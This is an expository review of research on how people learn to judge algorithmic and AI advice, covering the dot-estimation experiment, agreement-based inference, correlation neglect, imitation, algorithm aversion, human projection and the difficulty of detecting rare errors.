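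The rational user in this framework knows how often the algorithm and the person are right in each kind of case. Participants in the no-aid arm did not know this and may have had no way to find out, so a gap between their performance and the benchmark would not prove that they reasoned badly. Kovach and colleagues note that when people don't know how a recommendation is produced, Bayes' rule gives no single correct response unless we add assumptions about what they believe. For example, people should copy the dot algorithm if they expect it to be nearly perfect, but ignore it if they expect random numbers.

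Paid questions about beliefs would also help here by allowing a second benchmark, based on what each person says she believes. Suppose a participant says that her own errors are typically 20 and the algorithm's are 10, and that neither is biased. If the errors are also independent, she should give the advice a weight of 0.8. If she gives it 0.3, she is not making good use of the advice, even given her own beliefs. If she gives it 0.8 and still does badly because the algorithm's errors are really 60, she used the advice sensibly but misjudged its quality.

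## Judging advice by comparing it with one's own estimate

Users who never see a correct answer can compare the advice mainly with their own estimate. Biermann and colleagues thought this comparison gave participants in the no-aid arm a chance to learn. How much participants could learn from it depends on how much they knew about their own errors.

### What the gap between two estimates reveals

A numerical estimate can be split into the truth, a bias that stays the same from case to case, and noise that varies around zero:

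own estimate = truth + own bias + own noise

advice = truth + algorithm's bias + algorithm's noise

When the user subtracts her own estimate from the advice, the truth drops out:

advice − own estimate = (algorithm's bias − own bias) + (algorithm's noise − own noise)

Over many cases the noise averages out, and the average gap approaches the difference between the two biases. Neither bias can be worked out from the gap alone. Suppose a shop manager finds that the algorithm's forecasts are on average 10 customers below her own. On average, the algorithm may be 10 too low while she is right, she may be 10 too high while the algorithm is right, or the algorithm may be 50 too low while she is 40 too low. All three can produce exactly the same pairs of numbers, so another thousand forecasts would not help her choose between them.

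In the first round of the dot experiment, the average initial estimate was 1.4 below the truth on the log scale and the advice was 1.0 below. If we treat these errors as the two biases, the gap is −1.0 − (−1.4) = +0.4, so the advice was about 50% higher than the participant's own estimate. Suppose she is equally unsure about herself and the algorithm, and has no reason to expect either to guess too high or too low. By Bayes' rule, she should split the gap evenly, conclude that the algorithm is 0.2 too high and she is 0.2 too low, and revise her estimate to about 490 dots. The image had about 1,640 dots, so the advice was actually too low. She got the direction of the algorithm's bias wrong even though she reasoned correctly from what she knew.

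Splitting the gap unevenly does not help her either. If she trusts the algorithm completely, she attributes the whole gap to herself and thinks that the algorithm has no bias. If she trusts herself completely, she thinks that it is 0.4 too high. Any split between these extremes also makes her think that it is too high, when it is actually too low. To think that it is too low, she would have to believe beforehand that she undercounts dots by more than 0.4. If she knew that her own bias was −1.4, she could add the gap of 0.4 to get the algorithm's bias of −1.0. So a user can work out an algorithm's bias by comparison only as well as she knows her own.

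Repeating the task removes the noise from the comparison between the advice and a person's own estimate, but it cannot separate the algorithm's bias from the person's. This is a problem for the argument that participants could have learned through repetition. Adding a second algorithm would not separate the biases either, because the same data would still fit if the truth were higher and everybody's bias were lower by the same amount.

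Comparison can reveal more about noise. If the two sets of errors are independent and both estimates rise and fall one-for-one with the truth, the variation they share comes from the truth. Suppose that over several months the manager's forecasts have a variance of 500, the algorithm's have a variance of 200, and their covariance is 100. The true number of customers then has a variance of 100. Her noise has a variance of 400 and the algorithm's has a variance of 100, which are standard deviations of 20 and 10. She could therefore discover that the algorithm is less noisy than she is without counting any customers. Few people will do this calculation, though. It also gives the wrong answer if something makes both forecasts too high on the same days, because she would mistake the shared error for real variation in customers and think that both forecasts are better than they are.

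A single gap can also be informative if the user knows what caused it. For example, the manager may know about a street festival missing from the algorithm's data. If the algorithm forecasts 100 customers and she expects the festival to bring 60 more, she has good reason to think the forecast is about 60 too low. On an ordinary day, without such a reason, a gap of the same size should not worry her much.

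People don't seem to make this distinction well. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended towards what the paper calls naïve advice weighting, which means they averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

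A constant weight reduces accuracy in both kinds of case. Suppose the manager always gives the advice a weight of one half. On the festival day, she predicts 160 customers and the algorithm predicts 100. Her compromise of 130 is 30 too low, because 160 come. On an ordinary day, she predicts 140 and the algorithm predicts 100. Her compromise of 120 is 20 too high, because 100 come. She would have been right both times if she had kept her own prediction on the festival day and used the algorithm's on the ordinary day.

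Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two interventions. Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. Encouraging people to stop averaging, and to depart from the advice only on the basis of their private information, reduced it by 34%. Both interventions help users correct errors that arise because the algorithm lacks information they have. But a participant who does not know that the dot algorithm samples the wrong part of the image has no information with which to correct the resulting bias.

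### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

For yes-or-no questions, the user can count how often the advice agrees with her. If she is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A user who is right 70% of the time should agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions (63% where both are right plus 3% where both are wrong), and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54% (42% plus 12%). Her rate of agreement with each adviser therefore shows which one is better, even if she doesn't know exactly how accurate she is herself, as long as she is right more than half of the time.

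The signal is weak, however, because the two advisers differ by 30 percentage points in accuracy but by only 12 in how often they agree with her. The table shows how many decisions a user would need to tell them apart, using a one-sided test of whether an adviser is more than 60% accurate, at the 5% level with 80% power.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser | Agreement with a 90% accurate adviser | Decisions needed |
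|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 426 |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | 104 |
| 80% | 56% | 74% | 44 |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 23 |
| 100% | 60% | 90% | 13 |

The last row, for a user who is always right, also gives the number needed by a user who sees the outcomes, because both know every correct answer. For a user who is right 70% of the time, seeing the outcomes reduces the number needed from 104 to 13. The people who most need advice are in the upper rows, where they can learn the least about its quality by comparing it with their own estimates.

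Estimating an adviser's accuracy from an agreement rate is harder than ranking two advisers, because the user has to know her own accuracy. The formula gives the same result if p and q are swapped. A 70% accurate user agrees with a 90% accurate adviser 66% of the time, and so does a 90% accurate user with a 70% accurate adviser. If the first user wrongly believes she is 90% accurate, she will conclude that her adviser is only 70% accurate.

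Overconfidence of this kind seems to affect how people use AI advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking with AI predictions and found that people respond too little to the AI mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information, and less because they underrate the AI.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point out that a user who treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate good advisers unless she is always right. In the example, she would take the 90% accurate adviser to be 66% accurate. They suggest that people can do better by considering their own confidence. When the user is sure of her answer, she can be almost as sure that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, and should trust that adviser less in future. When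 she is guessing, disagreement should hardly affect her opinion of the adviser.

Suppose the 70% accurate user is sure about half of the questions, of which she gets 90% right, and guesses on the other half. She will agree with any adviser on about half of her guesses, so she should leave those questions out of the comparison. On the questions she is sure about, she agrees with the better adviser 82% of the time and with the worse one 58%. She then needs 23 of these questions to tell the advisers apart, or about 46 questions in total. If she counted every agreement equally, she would need 104. This method only works if she is more accurate when she feels sure.

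### When the user and the adviser make the same mistakes

Both methods assume that the adviser's errors are independent of the user's. If an algorithm has learned from the decisions of people like the user, or works from the same misleading information, it will tend to agree with her when she is wrong. The dot experiment had this problem with numerical estimates. The algorithm and most participants guessed too low, so a participant whose estimate was close to the advice usually shared its error.

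Pescetelli and Yeung designed four advisers to separate agreement with the participant from accuracy. The table shows the advisers' expected behaviour over 100 decisions in which the participant is initially right 70 times.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Total agreement | Adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 65 | 15 | 80 | 80% |
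| Accurate, agrees less | 55 | 5 | 60 | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 55 | 25 | 80 | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 45 | 15 | 60 | 60% |

The accurate adviser that agrees less often is the most useful, because it corrects 25 of the participant's 30 mistakes. The inaccurate adviser that often agrees corrects only 5, but a participant who judges by agreement will still prefer it to the first.

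Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping information as if it were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes correlation neglect in a model of when AI assistance improves decisions. Part of the effect of assistance in this model comes from what the AI adds to what the person already knows, so an algorithm that shares the user's information may agree with her constantly and still be of little use.

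### Trust formed without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the outcomes. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which contained more and how sure they were. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Only half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

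In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Participants met each adviser about 100 times. Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and changed their answers more in response to them. The groups with and without feedback did not differ significantly.

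This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that people can never judge advice without seeing outcomes. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. In the group without feedback, the accurate advisers influenced participants' answers significantly more, but the difference in competence ratings was not significant (p = 0.07). By the formula, a 70% accurate person should agree with the accurate advisers 62% of the time and with the less accurate ones 54% of the time. Someone who only counted agreements would need about 236 encounters to detect that difference reliably, so we should not expect every participant to have noticed it.

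These participants also had help that those in the no-aid arm lacked. They could compare four advisers with each other, and after each block of trials the researchers told everyone, including the group without feedback, what percentage of their own final answers had been correct. This percentage could not show which adviser was best, but it gave people an idea of their own accuracy, which they need to interpret agreement with an adviser.

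The second experiment used the four advisers in the table above with another 46 people. Participants who received feedback gave higher competence ratings to accurate advisers and, to a lesser extent, to advisers who agreed with them. Without feedback, ratings depended on agreement, and accuracy made no significant difference. However, the competence score combined several questions, including one about how likeable the adviser was, and people may simply like those who agree with them.

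The influence of the advice differed slightly from the ratings. Participants without feedback were influenced more by advisers who usually agreed with them, but also somewhat more by accurate ones. Pescetelli and Yeung explain this by proposing that people gave more weight to agreement when they felt sure. Accurate advisers would agree more often in those cases, even if their overall agreement rate was the same. If this is right, people used a valid cue that did not show up in their ratings, and a test that only asks them what they think of the adviser could miss it.

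Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied which adviser people choose when they can have only one. They ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 participants, who compared either boxes of dots or the dates of historical events. Participants first used two advisers separately, 60 times each in the dots task, and then chose between them on each trial.

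Participants could distinguish accurate from inaccurate advisers even without feedback, but they also favoured advisers who tended to agree with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed more, participants who saw the correct answers overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Among those who did not see the answers, preferences varied widely, with some people preferring the accurate adviser and others the agreeable one. The same method of judging advice evidently did not work equally well for everyone, which a group average would hide.

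The advisers in these experiments were computer programs, but Pescetelli and Yeung gave theirs photographs and voices, so participants may have treated them as people. Lu and Yin (2021) studied machine-learning models instead in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. In three randomised experiments, people who knew nothing about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on the cases they felt confident about. This effect changed once they learned how well the model had performed overall. Pescetelli and Yeung propose the same cue, and it has the same weakness, because a model that shares the user's confident mistakes will look better than one that corrects them.

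### Advice that fits what people already believe

Bayes' rule can justify trusting advice more when it agrees with what one already thinks. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) made this argument about news in *Media Bias and Reputation*. A reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality should think better of it when its reports match what she expected, because accurate reports are more likely than inaccurate ones to match well-founded expectations.

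Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested this in a laboratory with 307 participants. The computer drew a ball from a jar of ten, six or seven of them green and the rest blue, and participants guessed its colour. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Participants received the first piece of advice free and could then pay for advice from the same adviser about a second ball.

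Suppose the jar has seven green balls and there are 200 advisers, 100 of each kind. On average, 70 of the perfect ones and 50 of the defective ones say "green". An adviser who says "green" is therefore perfect with probability 70/120, or 58%. For one who says "blue", the probability is 30/80, or 38%. With six green balls, the two probabilities are closer, at 55% and 44%.

The first piece of advice should sometimes affect whether people buy the second. If the adviser first recommends "blue" for the jar with seven green balls, its next recommendation will be right with probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 68.75%. Always guessing green is right 70% of the time, so the second recommendation is not worth buying. A correct guess paid 500 points, so if the first recommendation is "green", the second is worth about 46 points, more than its price of 5.

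Participants did not respond to this difference. They bought the second piece of advice about as often after "blue" as after "green", and were willing to pay about as much for it. Between 22% and 34% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment, either always bought all the advice on offer or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their previous purchase if their last guess had been correct, although every round had new advisers whose quality was unrelated to that of the old ones. About half of the participants did not change their beliefs about the adviser's quality.

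Participants took account of both the jar and the advice in their guesses, so they were not simply bad at using information. They followed "green" more readily than "blue", especially when the jar held seven green balls. They seem to have used the advice to learn about the ball, but not to have used the ball to learn about the adviser. Bregolin and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate beliefs about quality, which may have made those answers less careful, but participants spent real money on the purchases, which show the same pattern.

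Two differences in design could explain why this result seems to conflict with the Oxford experiments, where people trusted advisers who agreed with them. Participants there had about 100 encounters with each adviser, while participants here had one, after which even a perfect reasoner would have moved only from 50% to 58%. The Oxford advisers also agreed with a judgment the participant had just made, which may be more persuasive than a match with the contents of a jar. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun, which found that people rated financial advice higher when it matched their own views about investment.

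Even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can misjudge advice if she starts with a wrong belief. In the dot experiment, a participant who felt fairly sure that the first image had about 550 dots would have had good reason to think well of an algorithm that recommended 600, although both numbers were little more than a third of the true count.

### How use erodes the comparison

All of these methods depend on the user's own judgment, and using the advice can change it. Biermann and colleagues found signs of this in the dot experiment, where initial estimates drifted towards the algorithm's earlier recommendations. If a participant's estimates move halfway from her usual level to the algorithm's, her bias shrinks from −1.4 to −1.2. She becomes more accurate, but the gap between her and the algorithm also halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, although the algorithm has not changed.

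The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions. A user who is right 70% of the time, independently of the adviser, agrees with a 60% accurate adviser on 54% of questions. If she has picked up the adviser's habits and gives its answer unprompted on 30% of questions, agreement rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.54, or about 68%. That is slightly more than the 66% she would expect from an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time.

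In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) observed such imitation in an experiment with 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another crime or miss a court date if released before trial. They answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One group received no advice. For every defendant, another group gave an initial estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Participants never learned what the defendants had done.

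The researchers compared the distribution of participants' initial estimates with that of the algorithm's estimates using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.92 for people who received no advice and 0.32 for those who always received it. Participants made these initial estimates before seeing the advice on each defendant, so the difference must come from advice on earlier defendants.

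The clearest sign of imitation was that people who always saw the algorithm's advice almost stopped answering 0%. People without advice gave this answer in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never gave it, because its developers had trained it to minimise squared error, which discourages extreme predictions. People who followed the algorithm in this way lost a kind of estimate they were good at making, and also lost cases in which their disagreement with it would have been informative.

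Imitation had some benefit. Participants' initial estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 58% of cases when they always received advice, compared with about 52% when they received none. But Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement when they compared the initial estimates with what the defendants had done, so participants had mostly learned to predict the algorithm.

Giving advice less often seems to reduce imitation. In another group, a second program showed the advice only when it predicted that the advice would improve the participant's estimate, which was in 37% of cases. These participants answered 0% about as often as people without advice, and the divergence was 0.47. It was 0.52 when participants received advice on randomly chosen cases, so the reduction does not depend on selecting cases where the advice is likely to help. An organisation that wants its staff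 to keep an independent benchmark could withhold advice on some cases for this reason alone.

Users may also stop collecting the information they would need to judge independently. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses this in a theoretical model where a person receives advice and then decides how much further information to pay for. In its example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps a little if the patient is low-risk (30% probability), helps a lot if the condition is severe (10%), and does harm in a third condition (60%). Without advice, the doctor does better to run tests first. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have been more useful than the advice for deciding whether to treat.

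They prove that this cannot reduce the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible states, such as ill or healthy, at least for the broad class of information costs they study. It can reduce quality when there are three or more states. Quality here means the result of the final decision and excludes the effort the doctor saves, so advice that makes decisions worse may still seem helpful to her.

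The doctor in this model knows exactly how reliable the advice is. For a user who doesn't, skipping tests also makes the algorithm harder to check, because she relies on those tests to judge its advice. If gathering less information lowers her own accuracy from 70% to 60%, she needs 426 decisions instead of 104 to tell a 90% accurate adviser from a 60% accurate one.

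## Judging advice by seeing outcomes

Someone who learns the correct answers can compare the advice with them instead of with her own estimates, so she can see the algorithm's error even if her own judgment is poor. If she learns the outcome of every case promptly, she should find it fairly easy to tell how good the advice is. The dot experiment tested this under nearly ideal conditions, because participants in one arm saw the true number of dots after every round.

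### What correct answers changed in the dot experiment

The 312 participants in the outcome-feedback arm did much better than those without any aid. Biermann and colleagues report that revised estimates in the feedback arm were on average 0.479 from the truth on the log scale (wrong by a factor of about 1.6), compared with 0.897 in the no-aid arm (a factor of about 2.5). On the first image, which had about 1,640 dots, a participant earns two or three cents for an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.6, and nothing if it is too low by a factor of 2.5. The difference between the arms is about ten times its standard error, and feedback still improves performance if the researchers leave out all estimates below 100.

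Participants with feedback also stayed further from the advice, at an average distance of 0.711 compared with 0.426. Their revised estimates were 0.44 from the advice in round 1, before anybody had seen a correct answer, and 1.52 from it in round 2, when those in the no-aid arm were 0.88 from the same advice. The average distance then showed no clear trend, at 0.66 in rounds 3 to 9 and 0.69 in rounds 10 to 16. Participants seem to have got most of the benefit from the first correct answer.

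### What participants learned from the answers

A participant who sees the correct answer learns three things. Suppose she first estimates 400 dots, sees advice of 600, and then learns that there were 1,640. She knows that the advice was too low by a factor of 2.7, that her own estimate was too low by a factor of 4.1, and what 1,640 dots look like. If the next image seems about a quarter fuller, she can answer 2,050 without considering the algorithm's advice.

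The two versions of the paper differ on which of these mattered. In 2022, Biermann and colleagues wrote that participants with feedback did not understand the algorithm's quality any better, but did better because the last correct answer gave them a more useful starting point. They thought people were poor at judging the number of dots but good at judging how it changed, for example that it had roughly doubled since the last image.

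The 2025 version still discusses the starting point, but concludes that people have to experience the consequences of relying on an algorithm before they can assess it better. This idea comes from research on risky choices. In 1997, Myagkov and Plott distinguished between learning by thought, which means repeating a decision without seeing the results, and learning by experience, which means seeing them. Later studies of risky choices have produced conflicting results on whether thought alone makes people more rational. In the dot experiment, thought alone did not seem to be enough to help people assess the algorithm better.

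Which reading is right matters in practice. The last answer is a good starting point only if the next case resembles the last one. A physician can't start from the previous patient's diagnosis the way a pricing manager can start from last week's sales, but what she has learned about the algorithm's errors would still be useful with the next patient.

The table uses the published round-by-round figures for a rough check. It shows the average distance to the advice in rounds 2 to 16, when participants in the feedback arm had seen at least one correct answer.

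| | No aid | Outcome feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 0.635 | 0.792 | 0.157 |
| Revised estimate | 0.415 | 0.729 | 0.314 |

Half of the final difference between the arms was already present in participants' initial estimates, before they saw that round's advice, as we would expect if people with feedback started from the last correct answer and people without it started from the last recommendation. The other half arose after they saw the advice, because people with feedback moved much less towards it (0.06 on average, compared with 0.22 without feedback).

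Participants with feedback may have moved less toward the advice because they thought less of the algorithm or because they were more confident in themselves. In the revised version of their paper, Biermann and colleagues note that people with feedback seemed more confident in their initial estimates, probably because they had a better starting point. This confidence was reasonable, since their average initial estimate was usually more accurate than the advice. So participants may have correctly judged the algorithm's accuracy relative to their own without knowing much about its bias.

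The 2022 version's claim that participants understood the algorithm no better therefore seems too strong. But the experiment doesn't establish that they understood it better either, because it has no data on their beliefs and no group that saw correct answers without advice.

Jones and colleagues' experiments with language models are better evidence that people can learn about an adviser from outcomes. Feedback helped participants tell good models from bad ones, even though the answer to one question was little help with the next.

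### An algorithm that is accurate on only some cases

The 302 participants in the dot experiment's fifth arm saw crowded images in odd rounds and evenly spread ones in even rounds. The algorithm's estimates were much too low for the crowded images but accurate for the evenly spread ones. Participants also saw the correct answers and an explanation of the algorithm.

Biermann and colleagues found that revised estimates were closer to the advice in rounds where the advice was accurate. In rounds where it was inaccurate, they found no significant difference from the arm that had the same two aids but received only inaccurate advice. Seeing the algorithm do well on some images apparently did not make people trust it more on the others. The researchers conclude that people can learn when to rely on an algorithm if they have enough information.

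However, the distance to the advice can fall even if everyone ignores it. Suppose a participant ignores the algorithm and, drawing on earlier correct answers, estimates 1,800 for an image with 2,000 dots. If the advice is accurate, her estimate is 0.11 from it. If the advice is 740, her estimate is 0.89 from it. She would seem to follow the good advice much more closely, although she used neither. Since feedback helped people estimate well on their own, some of the reported difference probably arose this way. Comparing how far people moved from their initial to their revised estimates in the two kinds of round would be more informative.

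### Reactions to a visible error

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to keep using it. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. On this account, people learn from outcomes but give too much weight to a single bad one.

Participants in the fifth arm saw the algorithm fail badly in every odd round but kept using it in even rounds, or at least stayed close to it. Biermann and colleagues suggest that they were more forgiving than Dietvorst's participants because they could understand why the algorithm failed and when it would fail again. This is plausible, but everyone in that arm received the explanation, so there is no comparison group without it.

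Newer work also casts doubt on the idea that people are especially unforgiving towards algorithms. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked people in the United Kingdom to play the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own, and then learned the actual level. Half were told the adviser was an algorithm and half were told it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same forecasts. The first forecast was so bad that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, while the other nine were good.

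Between the first and second rounds, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice did not fall more than the weight they gave the expert's. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert's. The first result is weak evidence because the final sample had only 87 participants. Its 95% confidence interval is about ±0.27, so the experiment could have missed a substantial aversion to the algorithm. The second result was significant at the 5% level only after the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations.

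Both advisers gave the same forecasts, so a difference in how people came to use them cannot reflect a difference in quality. If the difference is real, what people learn from an adviser's record depends partly on who they think the adviser is. The screen also always showed participants the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods, which is help that many users lack. We therefore don't know how quickly participants would have recovered from the bad forecast if they had only the outcomes to judge by.

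### What people infer from a success or a failure

An outcome shows how the algorithm did on one case, and the user has to work out how it would do on others. With a human adviser, she can rely on her experience with other people. Someone who can't add will probably be bad at algebra too, and someone who solves hard problems can usually solve easy ones. These rules may not hold for an algorithm.

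Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is about how people reason.

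Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a problem. After seeing how the same adviser had done on a different problem, they could revise their prediction. For every 10 percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, their initial predictions were about 6.5 points lower for the person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT, although the right adjustment for ChatGPT was zero. When revising, they lowered their predictions more after a failure on an easy problem and raised them more after a success on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

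They found a similar pattern outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one a parent asked. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

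The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents examples of Dewey's mistakes. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and the other saw equally useless answers that seemed bizarre. The bizarre answers reduced parents' beliefs in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable mistakes did. At the end, 39% of the parents who had seen the bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so many parents turned down good advice because the chatbot's mistakes seemed strange.

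Other studies suggest that this difficulty is fairly general. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which people predicted an adviser's performance on one task from its performance on another. Their predictions were good when the adviser was human and poor when it was a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives the example of a model that computes an economic quantity correctly but gets a basic arithmetic question wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

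A person who uses one chatbot for recipes, tax and medical advice may see hundreds of outcomes and still know little about how good its advice will be on the next kind of question she asks. This problem doesn't arise in the dot task, because participants answer the same kind of question in every round.

### Outcomes that users never see

In the dot experiment, participants saw the correct answer whatever they had done, but in many real decisions, the user's action determines which outcome they see. A lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether the defendant would have come to court.

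Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and follows an algorithm that recommends refusing 200 of them. Of the 800 people who get a loan, 40 default. The invented figures below show two situations that would look the same to the lender.

| | Many bad applicants | Few bad applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 60 |
| Defaults among the 800 loans | 40 | 40 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 160 | 20 |
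| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 40 | 180 |
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 78% |

In the first situation, the algorithm is very good at spotting bad applicants. In the second, it does little better than refusing 200 people at random, which would leave 48 defaults instead of 40. The lender sees 40 defaults among 800 loans either way, and she could not tell which situation she was in by following the algorithm for another year. She could find out by lending to 20 randomly chosen people whom the algorithm would refuse, since about 16 of them would default in the first situation and about 2 in the second. This experiment would cost her money, and a similar one might be unacceptable in medicine or criminal justice.

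Users who abandon an algorithm can also lose the chance to see how well it would have done. If an adviser is right 80% of the time and everybody gives it up for good after its first mistake, 89% of users will have dropped it within ten cases. People who underrate an algorithm may therefore never discover their mistake, whereas people who overrate it keep using it and can find out. In the flood experiment, participants could recover from the bad first forecast because they continued to see the adviser's forecasts whether or not they used them.

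Dreyfuss and Raux studied a case in which people saw only the outcomes of their own choices. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and then learned whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. Participants could see which kind each problem was. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so participants did best if they gave it only the hard ones.

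At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. When the researchers presented the AI in a human-like way, with a name and a typewriter effect, 34% of participants assigned it all 20 problems, compared with 15% when they presented it as a neutral black box. The best choice leads to 14.4 correct solutions on average, compared with 13.2 for assigning every problem to the AI and 10.1 for assigning every problem to people. Relying entirely on the AI is therefore a much smaller mistake than never using it.

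Dreyfuss and Raux attribute it to human projection. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems may conclude that it is also better at easy ones. If she then gives it the easy ones too, she no longer sees how people would have done on them.

Chance may also explain part of the result. Suppose a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, then compared their records. The AI would solve at least as many as the people about 30% of the time, even though it is worse. But chance cannot explain why fewer participants made the mistake when the AI looked less human, since the success rates were the same in both groups.

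### Late and noisy outcomes

An outcome may arrive too late to be useful. A mortgage can take years to go bad, and by then the lender may be using a different algorithm. If outcomes take two years and the developer releases a new version every six months, each outcome is evidence about a version that is four releases old. A firm can still have its managers practise on hypothetical cases, as Biermann and colleagues point out, but without known answers the managers can learn only by thinking about the cases.

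Other outcomes arrive quickly but depend heavily on luck. People will often lose money on a gamble after good advice and sometimes win after bad advice. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from TWI, a research institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, describes an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. One algorithm maximised the expected payoff, and another tried to choose what the person would want, based on their earlier decisions. Participants mostly stuck to their decision to delegate or not. After a payoff of zero, they were more likely to stop using the second algorithm, but not the first. A zero payoff is weak evidence of whether either algorithm chose well, so at least some people seem to have reacted to bad luck.

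In medicine, noisy outcomes make it hard for one physician to judge an algorithm's advice from her own patients. Suppose that 60% of patients recover without a treatment and 70% recover with it. A physician who follows an algorithm's advice to give the treatment will see most of her patients recover, but most would have recovered anyway. To detect the difference reliably (at the 5% level with 80% power), she would need to compare about 350 patients who received the treatment with 350 similar patients who did not. She might not see that many patients with the same condition in her career.

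### Rare errors

Even when every outcome is prompt and clear, a user may not see enough of them. This is most likely with algorithms that are usually right. If an algorithm makes an error in a share p of cases, independently from one case to the next, the probability that n cases in a row contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A user who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% needs enough error-free cases that, if the rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors would be at most 5%. For n independent cases, that probability is 0.99ⁿ. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so she needs 299 cases without an error. As a rule of thumb, the required number is 3 divided by the error rate.

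| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed without an error | Time at ten cases a working day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 days |
| 5% | 59 | 6 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | More than a year |

If she sees one error, she needs 473 cases instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. If she sees the outcomes of only half her cases, she needs about twice as many. If she is worried about a group that makes up a tenth of her patients, she needs 299 patients from that group, or about 3,000 in all. The health-care algorithm that was biased against Black patients had a flaw that affected one group, and such flaws are easy to miss when the overall record is good.

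Users with less experience will often disagree about the same algorithm. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, about 36% of users will have seen no error after 50 cases. Others will have seen two or three, and may reasonably think it is much worse than it is.

Rare errors are particularly misleading when they are also large, because people seem to judge advisers by how often they are right. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants. In most of them, people chose repeatedly between lotteries with unknown odds, with advice from a human and an algorithm. Some of the algorithms recommended the lottery with the higher expected payoff, and others the lottery that paid more most of the time. With experience, participants came to prefer the adviser who favoured the lottery that paid more most of the time, even if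 it paid less on average. This often reversed their initial preference for a person or an algorithm. The effect depended on how easily participants could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

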